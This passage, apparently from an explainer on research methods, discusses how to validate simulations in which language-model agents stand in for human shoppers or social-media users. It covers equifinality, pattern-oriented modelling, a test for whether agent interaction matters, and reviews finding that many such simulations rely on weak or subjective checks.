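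Asking the simulated shoppers for their reasons would help only if those reasons matched what holds back the human shoppers and also influenced the simulated shoppers' choices. If the agents in simulation A cited the price but it didn't influence their choices, they might still refuse to buy after a price cut.

Taillandier and colleagues describe a partial remedy from classical agent-based modelling, called pattern-oriented modelling. A simulation has to reproduce several known patterns at once, at different levels and over different periods. If records show that an earlier price cut reduced refusals from 60 to about 20, researchers can reject simulation B. Taillandier and colleagues think this is harder with language models, because researchers can't inspect the competing rules and reject those that fail.

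They also propose a test of whether the agents' discussions affect the simulation's overall result. A researcher would replace the agents with simple ones that never interact but make each choice as often as the original agents did. If the overall result stays the same, the exchange of reasons probably doesn't help explain it.

The 70 experiments address equifinality better than a single matching total would, because they measured how people's responses changed. A model with the wrong causes would often have predicted the wrong changes. But success with short survey experiments may not carry over to a new law or a price that nobody has tried. Anthis and colleagues note that Hewitt's team did not report how well GPT-4 did on the results that people found hard to predict, which would be the most useful for science.

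Most simulations with interacting agents have had much weaker tests. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 such simulations. An earlier version of the review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), reports that 15 of the 35 relied entirely on subjective judgements, such as whether the agents seemed believable, and that most used a single run. Some researchers asked a language model to judge how realistic the agents were.

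Comparing a simulation with real data helps only if the data are relevant to the question being studied. Researchers who simulate social media usually want to know how a platform's design affects its users, but Larooij and Törnberg found that they often check only whether the simulated posts read like real ones. A simulation may also reproduce a well-known social pattern because the model's training data included scientific papers describing it.

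Larooij and Törnberg require, at minimum, that a test concern the mechanism or outcome the simulation is supposed to inform, that the evidence come from people, and that the result hold over several runs. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) likewise argues that studies that claim more need more validation. By these standards, a simulation that has repeatedly matched sunscreen sales could support a forecast at today's prices. Before using it to recommend a price cut, a company should check it against a real price change, preferably one after the model's training ended.
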